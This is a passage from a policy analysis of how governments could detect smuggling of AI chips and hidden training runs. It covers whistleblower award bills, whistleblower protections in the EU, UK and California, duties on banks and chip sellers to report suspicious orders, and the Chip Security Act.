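The investigations would take much more work. If one tip in five were credible, BIS would have to open 400 formal investigations a year, or two to three for each of its roughly 150 criminal investigators. If a typical case stayed open for three years, the average investigator would eventually carry about eight cases on top of the 26 counted in mid-2025. The numbers could be much lower or higher, since nobody knows how many people would come forward or how many of their reports would overlap with existing cases.

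BIS could technically meet the deadline without investigating. The Senate text does not define "formal investigation", so a file that an agent has opened but not read might count as one. The bill sets no consequence for missing the deadline. An overloaded office could also call doubtful reports "not credible" and then would not have to investigate them. That would be unfair to the people who sent them, because BIS could ban people from reporting again after several such findings.

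The deadline could also distort BIS's priorities. BIS would have to investigate every credible report from a whistleblower, even one about a minor paperwork breach, but would not have to investigate a lead from its own analysts about a thousand missing servers. The bill does not give priority to AI chips. BIS might keep control of its priorities by investigating minor reports briefly, as long as a "formal" investigation was not taken to mean a lengthy one.

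Updates would create more routine work. With 2,000 tips a year and four updates for each, BIS would send about 8,000 messages a year. The number would grow with each new year's tips because the Senate text does not say when updates stop, even after BIS has rejected a report. Johnson's draft for the State Department ends the duty to send updates when officials find the report not credible or complete the investigation. BIS could automate most of the messages, but that would make them somewhat less useful.

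The 120-day deadline for setting up the programme may be the least realistic. FinCEN had only proposed its award rules after more than five years, and the SEC took about ten months. Johnson's draft allows 120 days for interim rules and 270 for final ones. The Senate bill does not expressly require BIS to write rules, though BIS would need some before it could judge competing claims fairly.

### The dispute over paying for export tips

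Supporters can point to a gap in existing programmes. If a server maker knowingly sold $150 million worth of chips to a front company, an employee who proved it might get neither an award nor clear federal protection. Rounds's office says that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. The maximum civil fine for a single sale of that size would exceed BIS's entire 2025 budget. Analysts at IAPS, CNAS and the conservative think tank American Compass have recommended an award programme at BIS, as has the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China.

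The programme would not need to succeed often to cover its running costs. FinCEN has budgeted at most $1.8 million a year for its new system. If BIS spent that much and paid every award at 30 percent, it would break even with about $2.6 million a year in fines it would not otherwise have collected. Its costs would probably be higher, because investigations are expensive, but a single large fine from a negligent supplier could fund the programme for many years.

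IAPS adds that BIS already knows the exporters, distributors and freight companies whose staff it would need to reach. The Treasury mostly deals with banks. A warehouse worker who has never heard of FinCEN might see a BIS poster at work about the awards. The bill would require BIS to publicise the programme, but BIS would again have to pay for this from its existing budget.

Few opponents have made their case in public, and only one member of the House committee voted against the bill. According to IAPS, business groups worried that earlier programmes might lead employees to exaggerate, bypass their own companies or drive up compliance costs. Exaggerated tips about chips could particularly harm honest customers. If BIS asked a server maker about a start-up in Jakarta, the server maker might stop selling to the start-up long before anyone knew whether the tip was true. The sworn statement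 in the Senate text would discourage deliberate lies but not sincere mistakes.

A more serious objection is that BIS often fails to act on what it already knows. Even a well-documented new tip about Megaspeed might have changed little. IAPS replies that insiders bring better leads and that BIS is hiring. Those points address a shortage of staff, but the Megaspeed case seems to have stalled for other reasons, and awards can't help when senior officials are unwilling to pursue a case.

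The fund could also tempt BIS to put collecting fines ahead of stopping smugglers. Because BIS could spend leftover fines on enforcement in general, it would gain more from a careless American company that could pay than from a front company that could not. IAPS therefore wants to limit the fund to awards and the programme's own costs. The temptation would be modest, since BIS could use the money only after paying all outstanding awards. But BIS would be drawn to the same cases that already produce the largest awards, so both the agency and the whistleblower would have reason to prefer a fine to a quick seizure.

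Congress would struggle to tell which side was right, because neither version requires BIS to publish how many tips it receives, how many it investigates or how long people wait for awards. Johnson's draft for the State Department would require an annual report on awards and the cases that led to them. Adding an annual report to the chip bill would cost little and would show whether BIS lacks information or the capacity to use it.

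The retaliation clause depends far less on the answer to that question. Courts would enforce it, so it would add little work for BIS's agents, and it would help the salesperson keep her livelihood even if BIS never collected a fine. Congress could pass the clause without the awards.

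## Legal protection without rewards: the EU, the UK and California

European lawmakers have largely chosen to protect people who report, but not to pay them. The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum rules that each of the 27 member states must write into its own law, so an employee in Munich relies on a German statute. The UK left the EU before the deadline to adopt these rules and has its own, older law. California has separate rules for staff of the companies that train the largest AI models.

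### What the Whistleblower Directive gives an employee

The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. They may be employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff, job applicants or people who work for a supplier. The breach can be at another organisation they deal with, so a freight agent could report a customer. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives whom an employer might punish instead.

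The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers the subject. People who make an honest mistake remain protected, but member states must penalise those who knowingly report false information.

Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel. Employees can use it or report directly to the authority their country has designated. Either way, they should get an acknowledgement within seven days and hear within three months what the recipient has done or plans to do. An authority can take up to six months if it can justify the delay. It must also tell them the final outcome, and if the matter belongs to another authority, it must forward the report and tell them it has done so. BIS does not promise people who use its tip line an acknowledgement, updates, the final outcome or a referral.

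A whistleblower can go public if she has reported to the authority and it has not taken appropriate action within the time limit. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because officials are colluding with the company. If the directive covers the breach, these rules would help someone whose tip was part of a stalled investigation like the one into Megaspeed. Going public would still be risky, because she may not be able to tell whether the authority is doing nothing or quietly building a case.

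If she loses her job, she has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the employer was retaliating, and the employer must prove that it had good reasons. The presumption helps her because managers seldom write down that they dismissed someone for reporting. By contrast, most of the American laws described earlier first require the employee to show some link between the report and the dismissal.

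Employers cannot use a confidentiality agreement or an arbitration clause to take these rights away. The Senate's version of the chip bill has no equivalent of either rule. The directive does not excuse someone who committed a crime to get the documents.

All 27 member states had passed laws to apply the directive by April 2026, but none fully complied with it, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). Campaigners for stronger protection run the site, but the European Commission also found widespread problems in its July 2024 assessment. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* reports that some countries had restricted people's freedom to report directly to an authority or made protection depend on the whistleblower's motive.

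There is little evidence of the directive's effect. In a 2017 survey, 81 percent of Europeans who had experienced or witnessed corruption had not reported it, mainly because they feared retaliation. The figure comes from the EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026), a study by an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and civic groups. The survey shows why the EU acted, but it predates the directive and so cannot show whether the law worked. The committee also consulted 84 organisations in 2026, but their answers can only describe problems, not measure how many more people now report. Member states must send the Commission yearly figures on reports, investigations and money recovered, but only if they hold those figures centrally.

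### Why the directive misses most chip smuggling

The directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, money laundering and data protection. Its annex includes the rules on moving defence products between member states but not the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which requires licences to export goods with both civil and military uses. An employee who reports an ordinary export-control breach therefore gets no protection from the directive itself.

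A lawyer could try to rely on another clause, which covers breaches "relating to the internal market", but that argument looks weak because selling servers to China is external trade. Member states may extend their laws beyond the directive, and some have. Germany's 2023 statute covers reports of any criminal offence, and exporting listed goods without a licence is generally a crime there. The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* reports that many stakeholders in its country visits thought the directive's scope was too narrow, though their main concern was workplace problems.

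The gap is wider if the shipment breaks only American rules. Suppose a Dutch reseller sends servers to China without the US licence it needs, but EU law does not require a licence for that model. The reseller's employee has seen no breach of EU law, so she has nothing to report under the directive. BIS is also not an authority that any member state has designated.

The bank's compliance officer would be better off in Frankfurt than in New York in one respect. The directive covers EU rules against money laundering and, unlike the American anti-money-laundering statute, does not exclude bank staff. She would still have to connect the $200 million payment to those rules, not just to a missing export licence.

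### Reporting a sanctions breach in the EU

Whistleblowers have stronger protection if the servers are going to Russia, because EU sanctions ban exports of advanced chips there. The EU has no general ban on exporting them to China, but its Russia sanctions restrict sales to some named companies in China and Hong Kong.

EU Directive 2024/1226 required member states to make serious sanctions breaches a crime by May 2025 and to apply the Whistleblower Directive to reports of these crimes. For goods with military uses, a seller can be guilty through serious negligence, so a salesperson reporting a sale would not need proof that her managers knew where the servers were going. The most serious offences must carry maximum corporate fines of at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million, none of which goes to the person who reported the breach.

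The Russia sanctions go further and require anyone in the EU with information that would help apply them to give it to their national authority within two weeks, subject to rules on professional secrecy. A freight agent in Antwerp who learned that a crate labelled "adapters" contained servers for Moscow would be legally required to report it. He could cite that duty if his employer objected, but the duty probably produces few reports by itself. Many workers will never have heard of it, and an authority can rarely prove what an employee who stayed silent knew.

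The agent could also use the Commission's sanctions whistleblower tool, which opened in March 2022. Anyone in the world can report past, current or planned breaches of about forty sanctions regimes, including export bans, according to Agence Europe's *Tool for reporting EU sanction violations* (2022). The European Commission's *EU sanctions whistleblower tool* accepts named reports by email and anonymous reports by online message. The Commission encourages people to give their names because it finds named reports more credible and easier to act on.

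The Commission first makes a preliminary inquiry. If it finds the report credible, it removes the sender's identity and passes the report to the member states concerned, as Baker McKenzie's *European Commission Introduces EU Sanctions Whistleblower Tool* explains. National authorities then decide whether to investigate and prosecute. Going through the Commission protects a technician who does not trust the police in a particular country, but it adds a step before anyone can stop a shipment.

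There seem to be no public figures that trace reports from the tool through to penalties. Such figures would be hard to compile because outcomes are spread across 27 countries and a prosecutor may not know that an anonymised file began with a whistleblower. The tool's record is therefore not enough to establish whether people will report sanctions breaches without a reward.

### The UK's protected disclosures

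British law protects a worker who makes a "protected disclosure" under the Employment Rights Act 1996. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or another listed kind of wrongdoing. If her employer dismisses her for it, she can claim compensation with no upper limit, no matter how long she has worked there. A confidentiality agreement cannot prevent the disclosure.

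How much she has to show depends on whom she tells. She can tell her employer on the basis of a reasonable belief. She can also tell a "prescribed person", an official body that Parliament or ministers have recognised for a particular subject, if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true. Telling anyone else, including a journalist, is harder to justify.

Until June 2025, this list did not include the bodies that enforced sanctions as recipients for reports of sanctions breaches, so a worker who wrote to them had less secure protection. An order by the Department for Business and Trade (2025) added the Treasury for financial sanctions. It also covers the business department for certain trade sanctions and the transport department for transport sanctions, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

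The Treasury acts through its Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), and the business department through its Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI). Gherson's *UK Government updates its guidance on reporting on breaches of trade sanctions* (2025) explains that workers can tell OTSI about suspected breaches involving military goods and some technology for Russia. They would most naturally report an ordinary export-licence breach to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax and customs authority, which enforces export controls at the border.

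British law is unusually useful in chip cases because it can protect workers who report crimes or breaches of legal duty under foreign law. A salesperson in London can therefore make a protected disclosure by telling her manager that a sale breaks US export rules, even if the sale is lawful in Britain.

She would have weaker protection if she told BIS, which is not a prescribed person. In most cases she would first have to raise the matter with her employer or a British authority, or have good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up. She also must not act for personal gain. Under the Act, rewards payable under an "enactment" do not count as personal gain, but a court might decide that this means only British laws. If it did, an employee who reported to an American agency in the hope of an award could lose her British protection.

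Some businesses, including banks, law firms and accountants, must tell OFSI if they know or reasonably suspect that someone has breached financial sanctions. OFSI describes in its 2024–25 review how it prepared letting agents, insolvency practitioners, art dealers and sellers of high-value goods for the same duty. Financial and legal firms have a similar duty to report breaches of trade sanctions to OTSI. Neither duty covers server distributors or data centres as such, so a technician's employer would usually not have to report a suspicious customer.

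OFSI recorded 473 suspected breaches in the financial year 2022–23, after Britain had imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia. This total is a poor measure of whistleblowing because it includes reports from firms that had to make them and covers financial sanctions of every kind. It also gives a bank's report of a misdirected payment the same weight as an insider's report of a smuggling network.

Neither OFSI nor OTSI has a reward scheme, but other British agencies pay for tips. Since November 2025 HMRC has offered informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax it collects if their information brings in at least £1.5 million. The competition authority pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. HMRC can choose not to pay, so a reward is less certain than under the SEC's scheme.

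Suppose a British distributor makes a £40 million profit by smuggling servers and hides it from HMRC. At the corporation tax rate of 25 percent, HMRC could recover £10 million, and an employee who reported the hidden profit might receive £1.5 million to £3 million. If the distributor paid its tax on time, the scheme would offer her nothing for proving the smuggling, even though HMRC also enforces the export rules. An older law lets HMRC reward people who help with any of its functions, which might include export enforcement, but it sets no amount.

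### Undeclared training runs and the EU's AI Act

Some insiders could report how the chips are being used. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, so the people who maintain the machines may notice a training run that no authority knows about. They can report it as a breach only if a law required the developer to declare it.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. It classifies the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The text in Mishcon de Reya's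 *Article 52 Procedure* also allows the Commission to classify a model that it discovers by other means, so a tip could lead directly to a model's classification.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If each chip in the invented order achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the 960 in the rented data centre would need about 300 days to reach 10^25 operations. All 4,000 would need about 72 days. A technician can count the servers and see when they are busy, but cannot tell from this whether a customer is training one model or twenty small ones. The cloud provider's engineers, or the developer's own staff, would have a better idea.

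According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, developers usually know in advance that a run will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve the chips. A developer may therefore have to give notice before training ends.

Two limits on this duty allow hidden training runs. It applies only to a "provider", meaning someone who develops a model and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* shows that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer planning a European launch would struggle to rely on these limits for long, but the Chinese developer in the invented order could train a model for use only in China and have no duty to the Commission.

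The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and documents in any EU language. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the sender is, which BIS cannot do with anonymous tips.

The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a model's provider. That includes contractors and suppliers, according to AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists breaches of the duties on general-purpose models among the subjects it accepts, so a missing notification should qualify.

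The AI Office has committed to acknowledging a report within seven working days and deciding within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. For the tool's first eight months, people who reported a breach of the AI Act alone had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the Whistleblower Directive's ban on retaliation did not apply to such reports until 2 August 2026. It is too early to know whether the tool has exposed a hidden training run.

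### California's law for AI developers

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. The 960 chips would take more than eight years to reach it, and even the full order would take about two. The law places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 does not require a company to declare a training run when it starts. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers above the threshold must report serious safety incidents. An undeclared cluster is therefore not a breach in itself, but it could be evidence of one if, for example, the company had made materially false statements about how it manages those risks.

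Any employee can get protection for reporting a breach of SB 53. Employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also get protection for reporting a serious danger when no law has been broken. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition, given in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also requires the model to act in one of several specified ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An engineer who sees only that a large number of chips are in use could seldom show such a risk.

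Members of this group can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, according to FindLaw. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief the board every quarter. If the law had applied to chipmakers, a concern about Nvidia's chief executive would have reached the company's directors.

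SB 53's protections do not cover contractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered them, and an analysis for the California Legislature records their removal. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat him as an employee, but relying on that would be a considerable risk.

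An older California law probably matters more for chip smuggling. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency about a suspected breach of state or federal law. Export controls are federal law and BIS is a government agency, so the salesperson should have protection if she works for the server maker in California. An employee who made the same report in another state could have a much weaker claim. California can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each violation, a small sum for a large server maker, but the salesperson could also sue for damages.

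### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would extend protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. As of June 2026 it was still in committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a suitable person at work. An "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI. Although its sponsors wrote the bill for people inside AI companies, this wording could cover chip smuggling. A salesperson who reported the illegal supply of 4,000 chips to an AI developer could argue that it was related to developing AI. A court might disagree if the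 chips were still in a warehouse and nobody could show what they were for.

The bill also covers a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, including a danger to national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the reference to a failure to respond. They argue that it makes the whistleblower prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and lets an employer cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53 and to protect people who go public when other channels fail.

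An employee who won her case under Grassley's bill would get much the same remedies as under the Senate's chip bill, including double her lost pay, and her employer could not force her into arbitration first. Grassley's bill offers no reward and would not fine the employer. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, because a large AI developer could easily afford to pay one dismissed engineer.

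### Which law would protect a data-centre contractor

Suppose a contractor maintains the cooling in a data centre and notices a large cluster that appears in none of the operator's public plans. He suspects that someone is using it for a secret training run. His legal protection if he reports it depends on where he works, who pays him and what law the run might break.

| Law | Would it cover the contractor? | What he would need to report |
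|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Yes, if he works in the EU, even if he is self-employed or works for a supplier | Reasonable grounds to think a provider failed to notify the Commission of a model |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Possibly, but probably not if he runs his own business | A crime, another broken legal duty or a danger, since Britain has no duty to declare training runs |
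| California's SB 53 | No, unless a court treats him as the developer's employee | A breach of SB 53, or in some jobs a catastrophic risk |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Yes, if he is an employee of the maintenance firm, but not if he is self-employed | A suspected breach of any state or federal law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Yes, against whoever pays him | A breach of federal law related to AI, or a serious danger that someone has failed to address |

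Only the EU's rules both clearly cover him and make some undeclared runs a breach in themselves. They also protect him best against indirect retaliation. If the data centre's operator cancelled the maintenance firm's contract because of his report, the directive would protect the firm as well. The American bill defines "employer" as someone who pays him, so an operator who only had him removed from the site might not be liable. Gitau and colleagues point out a similar gap for researchers whose organisations test AI models for developers.

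The technician in Southeast Asia falls outside all five. He could send the AI Office an anonymous report if he has a professional connection to the model's provider, but European law would probably not stop a Malaysian employer from dismissing him.

### Whistleblowers in proposed international agreements

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examine ten ways governments could detect training runs or data centres that are unauthorised under a future treaty limiting AI training. They group whistleblowers with satellite images and customs data because all of these need little or no access to the suspected country. By contrast, inspections need that country's consent, and tracking devices in chips need rules about hardware.

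For each method, the paper considers how a government might evade it. A government could employ only people it trusted, or divide the work so that few people understood its purpose. Most of the data centre's maintenance staff might believe that it served ordinary customers. Whistleblowers therefore work best alongside other methods. If satellite images show that a building uses a lot of power, for example, an engineer can explain what the power is for.

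In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that a government would have to defeat every layer to cheat safely. Three rely on security features in chips or on separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse.

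The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on how willing people are to speak. Suppose a secret project needs 500 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 39 percent in the first year and 63 percent over two years. But in a 2016 study of secrets that eventually came out, the physicist David Grimes estimated a rate of only about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, the chance in the first year falls to about 0.2 percent. He based this estimate on three cases and deliberately favoured the people keeping the secret, so the true figure could be much higher. People also do not decide independently, since a government that punishes the first person to speak will frighten the rest.

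Domestic whistleblower laws would give these people little help. The EU directive does not affect rules on classified information or member states' power to protect their essential security interests. An engineer on a secret government training run might therefore have less protection than one at a private company, even though the treaty would depend on her more. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty that relied on people like him would have to give them a safe way to report from abroad and somewhere to live afterwards.

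## Duties on suppliers and banks to report suspicious orders

A government that doubts whether individuals will speak up can require their employers to report instead. Such a duty binds every firm, so a careful seller loses less business to a careless one. The current duties for AI chips leave a large gap. An American seller who notices a red flag must resolve it before shipping. If she can't, she can turn the order down, but no general rule requires her to tell BIS, and the buyer can then try another seller.

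The table lists a duty on American banks, a duty on exporters in Malaysia and two duties that Washington has proposed.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for silence | Legal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports, in force | US banks and many other financial firms | Reason to suspect that a payment of $5,000 or more involves a crime | 30 days, or 60 if the bank cannot name a suspect | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches | Immunity from lawsuits over the report |
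| Chip Security Act, text of June 2026 | BIS would decide | A failed check on whether a chip is where it should be | BIS would decide, after allowing time for repairs | The same as for an export breach | None |
| Malaysia's rule of July 2025, in force | Exporters and shippers of US AI chips | A planned shipment, or suspicion of misuse | 30 days before the goods move | Fines and prison under the Strategic Trade Act | None specific to the notice |
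| US cloud proposal of 2024 | US cloud providers, also for their foreign resellers | Knowledge that a foreign customer is training a large model that could help cyberattacks | 15 days | Fines and prison under IEEPA | None comparable to the banks' |

### What banks must report

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if it has reason to suspect that a payment comes from a crime, or if the payment has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. The bank doesn't have to prove a crime. In the report, it describes the parties, accounts and dates, and explains what looked wrong.

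If the bank in the invented order is American, its compliance officer has to decide whether "a loan from an investor" reasonably explains $200 million from an unknown Hong Kong trading firm. She would probably ask the customer for the loan agreement and file a report if none arrived. She has 30 days to file after noticing the problem, but the servers left the data centre within two weeks of the inspection. The bank must also phone law enforcement immediately about urgent matters, but she has no way of knowing that a lorry is coming to collect the servers.

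Customers cannot sue a bank or its staff for reporting them. This immunity also covers voluntary reports to other government agencies, so the bank could give BIS the same facts. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also gives banks immunity when they share suspicions with one another. The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a report. A server maker has no such immunity, either for reporting a customer or for sharing suspicions. If it warned a competitor that a customer was a front company and was wrong, the customer could sue it for defamation.

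Failing to report can be expensive. The maximum civil fine for a wilful breach is around $286,000, but a bank that neglects its duties for years commits many breaches. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering, including its failure to report thousands of suspicious transactions.

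Banks outside the United States follow their own countries' rules, but American banks see some of their customers' payments. When a company in Hong Kong pays one in Malaysia in dollars, the money usually passes through a correspondent bank in the United States. That bank sees the companies' names and the amount, but seldom an invoice. Katten warns that the November 2026 rule on remote access could affect firms that finance data centres abroad. Banks that lend for these data centres therefore now have a commercial reason to ask who will rent the servers, and may soon know more than correspondent banks do.

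### Search terms for export evasion

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, so agents need a way to find the few that concern smuggled electronics. In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS issued their first joint alert on evasion of the export controls against Russia, which described warning signs and asked banks to write "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in any related report. An analyst could then find those reports with one search.

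A second alert in May 2023 added nine customs codes for goods that Russia badly wanted, including certain integrated circuits. It also told banks to look closely at new customers that had started trading in such goods after the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2023 the two agencies introduced another term, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", for evasion of export controls everywhere else. That term covers reports about AI chips bound for China or aircraft parts bound for Iran.

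In September 2023, FinCEN published an analysis of the 333 Russian reports that banks and other firms had filed over about 13 months. The reports covered nearly $1 billion in suspicious payments. Many described companies in third countries that seemed to be buying American goods for Russian users, and most of the American firms involved were in electronics. Based on the 2023 filing rate, the Russian reports made up about one in every 15,000 suspicious activity reports.

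That number could mean that banks rarely recognise export evasion, or that many who did recognise it left out the search term. The analysis describes patterns in the payments but does not count cases or penalties. Axelrod said in speeches at the time that his staff had used the reports to find leads and to choose companies for the Entity List, but outsiders cannot check how often. The results for Russia are also weak evidence about chips. Banks can learn a pattern from thousands of small payments for common components, but a front company buying chips may make a single huge purchase and disappear.

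In October 2024, BIS guidance warned that a bank can itself break the export rules if it finances a deal it knows breaches them. The guidance recommended that banks check customers against BIS's lists and ask about goods with military uses. But customs codes help a bank only when it sees shipping documents, as it does when it issues a letter of credit. Companies settle most international trade by ordinary transfer, where the bank sees only the payment.

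### Why banks report too much

A bank risks a large fine for missing a criminal and usually nothing for reporting an honest customer. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the effect of such fines in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). As fines rise, banks report more doubtful payments, and beyond a certain point higher fines make the reports less useful because the authorities can no longer pick out the serious cases.

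Suppose a bank has 10,000 business customers, 100 of them criminals. If it reports the 500 that look most suspicious, it might catch 80 of the criminals, and 16 percent of its reports would be right. If the risk of a fine leads it to report 3,000, it might catch 95, but only about 3 percent of its reports would be right. FinCEN staff would have to review 2,500 more reports to find 15 more criminals.

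The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. That figure comes from banks that want lighter rules, and it understates how much the government uses the reports because banks cannot see how often an agent searches the database without contacting them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated in 2020 that about 72 percent of investigators at six federal agencies had used such reports between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, since a database may help most investigators even if nobody opens most of its files.

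Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks choose more carefully what to report. FinCEN took a milder step in October 2025, when it told banks that they need not write down their reasons each time they decide against filing. This slightly reduces the incentive to file just to be safe.

### What chip sellers already tell BIS

Chip companies send BIS some information whether or not they suspect anyone. In January 2025, after TSMC's chips were found in a Huawei processor, BIS issued a rule for the factories that make advanced chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) set objective tests for risky transactions and required the factories to vet new customers and report more about them. A factory can easily tell when a customer is new, so it has less room for excuses than it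 would if the duty depended on suspicion.

The November 2026 rule added the monthly reports for buyers in the five countries with a raised risk of diversion, if those buyers have an American parent. National Law Review explains that each report is due on the first business day of the following month. It must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any other end users, and give the destination, product, quantity, processing performance and date. The required details do not include serial numbers, so if an agent found a smuggled server in Shenzhen, the reports alone would not show who had sold it.

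These reports also cover the buyers that BIS worries about least. Other buyers in the five countries need a licence, so BIS learns about them from the application. The front company in the invented order is outside the five countries, so the seller doesn't have to file a monthly report about it. She also doesn't need a licence as long as she doesn't know who is behind the purchase.

### The Chip Security Act

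This bill, separate from the one on whistleblower awards, would require companies to be able to check that exported AI chips have not been diverted. Only some versions of the bill would also require them to report what they find.

An August 2025 version of the bill from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a chip to "promptly report" certain credible information to the head of BIS. The duty covered information that the chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, that someone other than the approved user had it, or that someone had tampered with its security features. A marked-up draft, also from the House Rules Committee, moved the start of the duty from 180 days to one year after enactment.

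That duty would have begun only once a seller had permission to export, so it would not have covered orders that a seller refused at the outset or smugglers who never asked for permission.

The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), and the Commerce Department would have had a year to write rules for reporting unapproved movements and changes of user. The House's China committee also described reporting as compulsory for chipmakers, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

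By June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, had offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that made the duty optional. BIS would have to finish its rule within a year, and the rule "may include" a reporting requirement. BIS would ask the public which companies the duty should cover and how they should submit reports.

Huizenga's June version also changed the trigger for reporting. Under the August version, a company had to report only if it learned of a problem. It would now report if its checks could not rule out that a chip had gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to find and repair any fault. A chip that stops responding could therefore be reportable in itself. That would help with the 380 servers that left the technician's data centre, provided the checks included some kind of signal from the chips.

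The text accepts several kinds of checks, including location signals, periodic on-site audits and written statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for. A written statement's reliability depends on who signs it, and the defendants in the March 2026 server case allegedly fooled auditors with dummy servers. The text also rules out forcing companies to change the hardware or install a switch that disables a chip remotely.

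Signals from chips would create a different problem, because legally held chips also sometimes fail to respond. If companies checked a million exported chips every month and 1 percent didn't respond, 10,000 would need explaining. Companies might trace 95 percent of those to power cuts, repairs and bad connections. The remaining 500 a month would still produce 6,000 reports a year, or 40 for each of BIS's roughly 150 criminal investigators. BIS could reduce the number by asking for one report per customer, and it could give priority to cases where many chips stop responding at the same time.

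If BIS created the duty, breaking it would violate ECRA and carry the same fines and prison terms. None of the operative clauses protects a company from a lawsuit by a customer it reports. A compulsory report would be easier to defend in court than a voluntary one, but a clause like the one that protects banks would remove the doubt.

The June text would also let the Commerce Department keep a register of exported chips with their location and current user, which could be more useful than the reports. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. An inspector could then check a data centre against the register without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. The department could also waive any of the bill's requirements if it found that they placed too great a burden on American competitiveness, after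 giving Congress 30 days' notice.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final defence bill. Her anonymous sources said the text had changed very little, but Congress had not yet released it, so it was unclear whether reporting would be compulsory.

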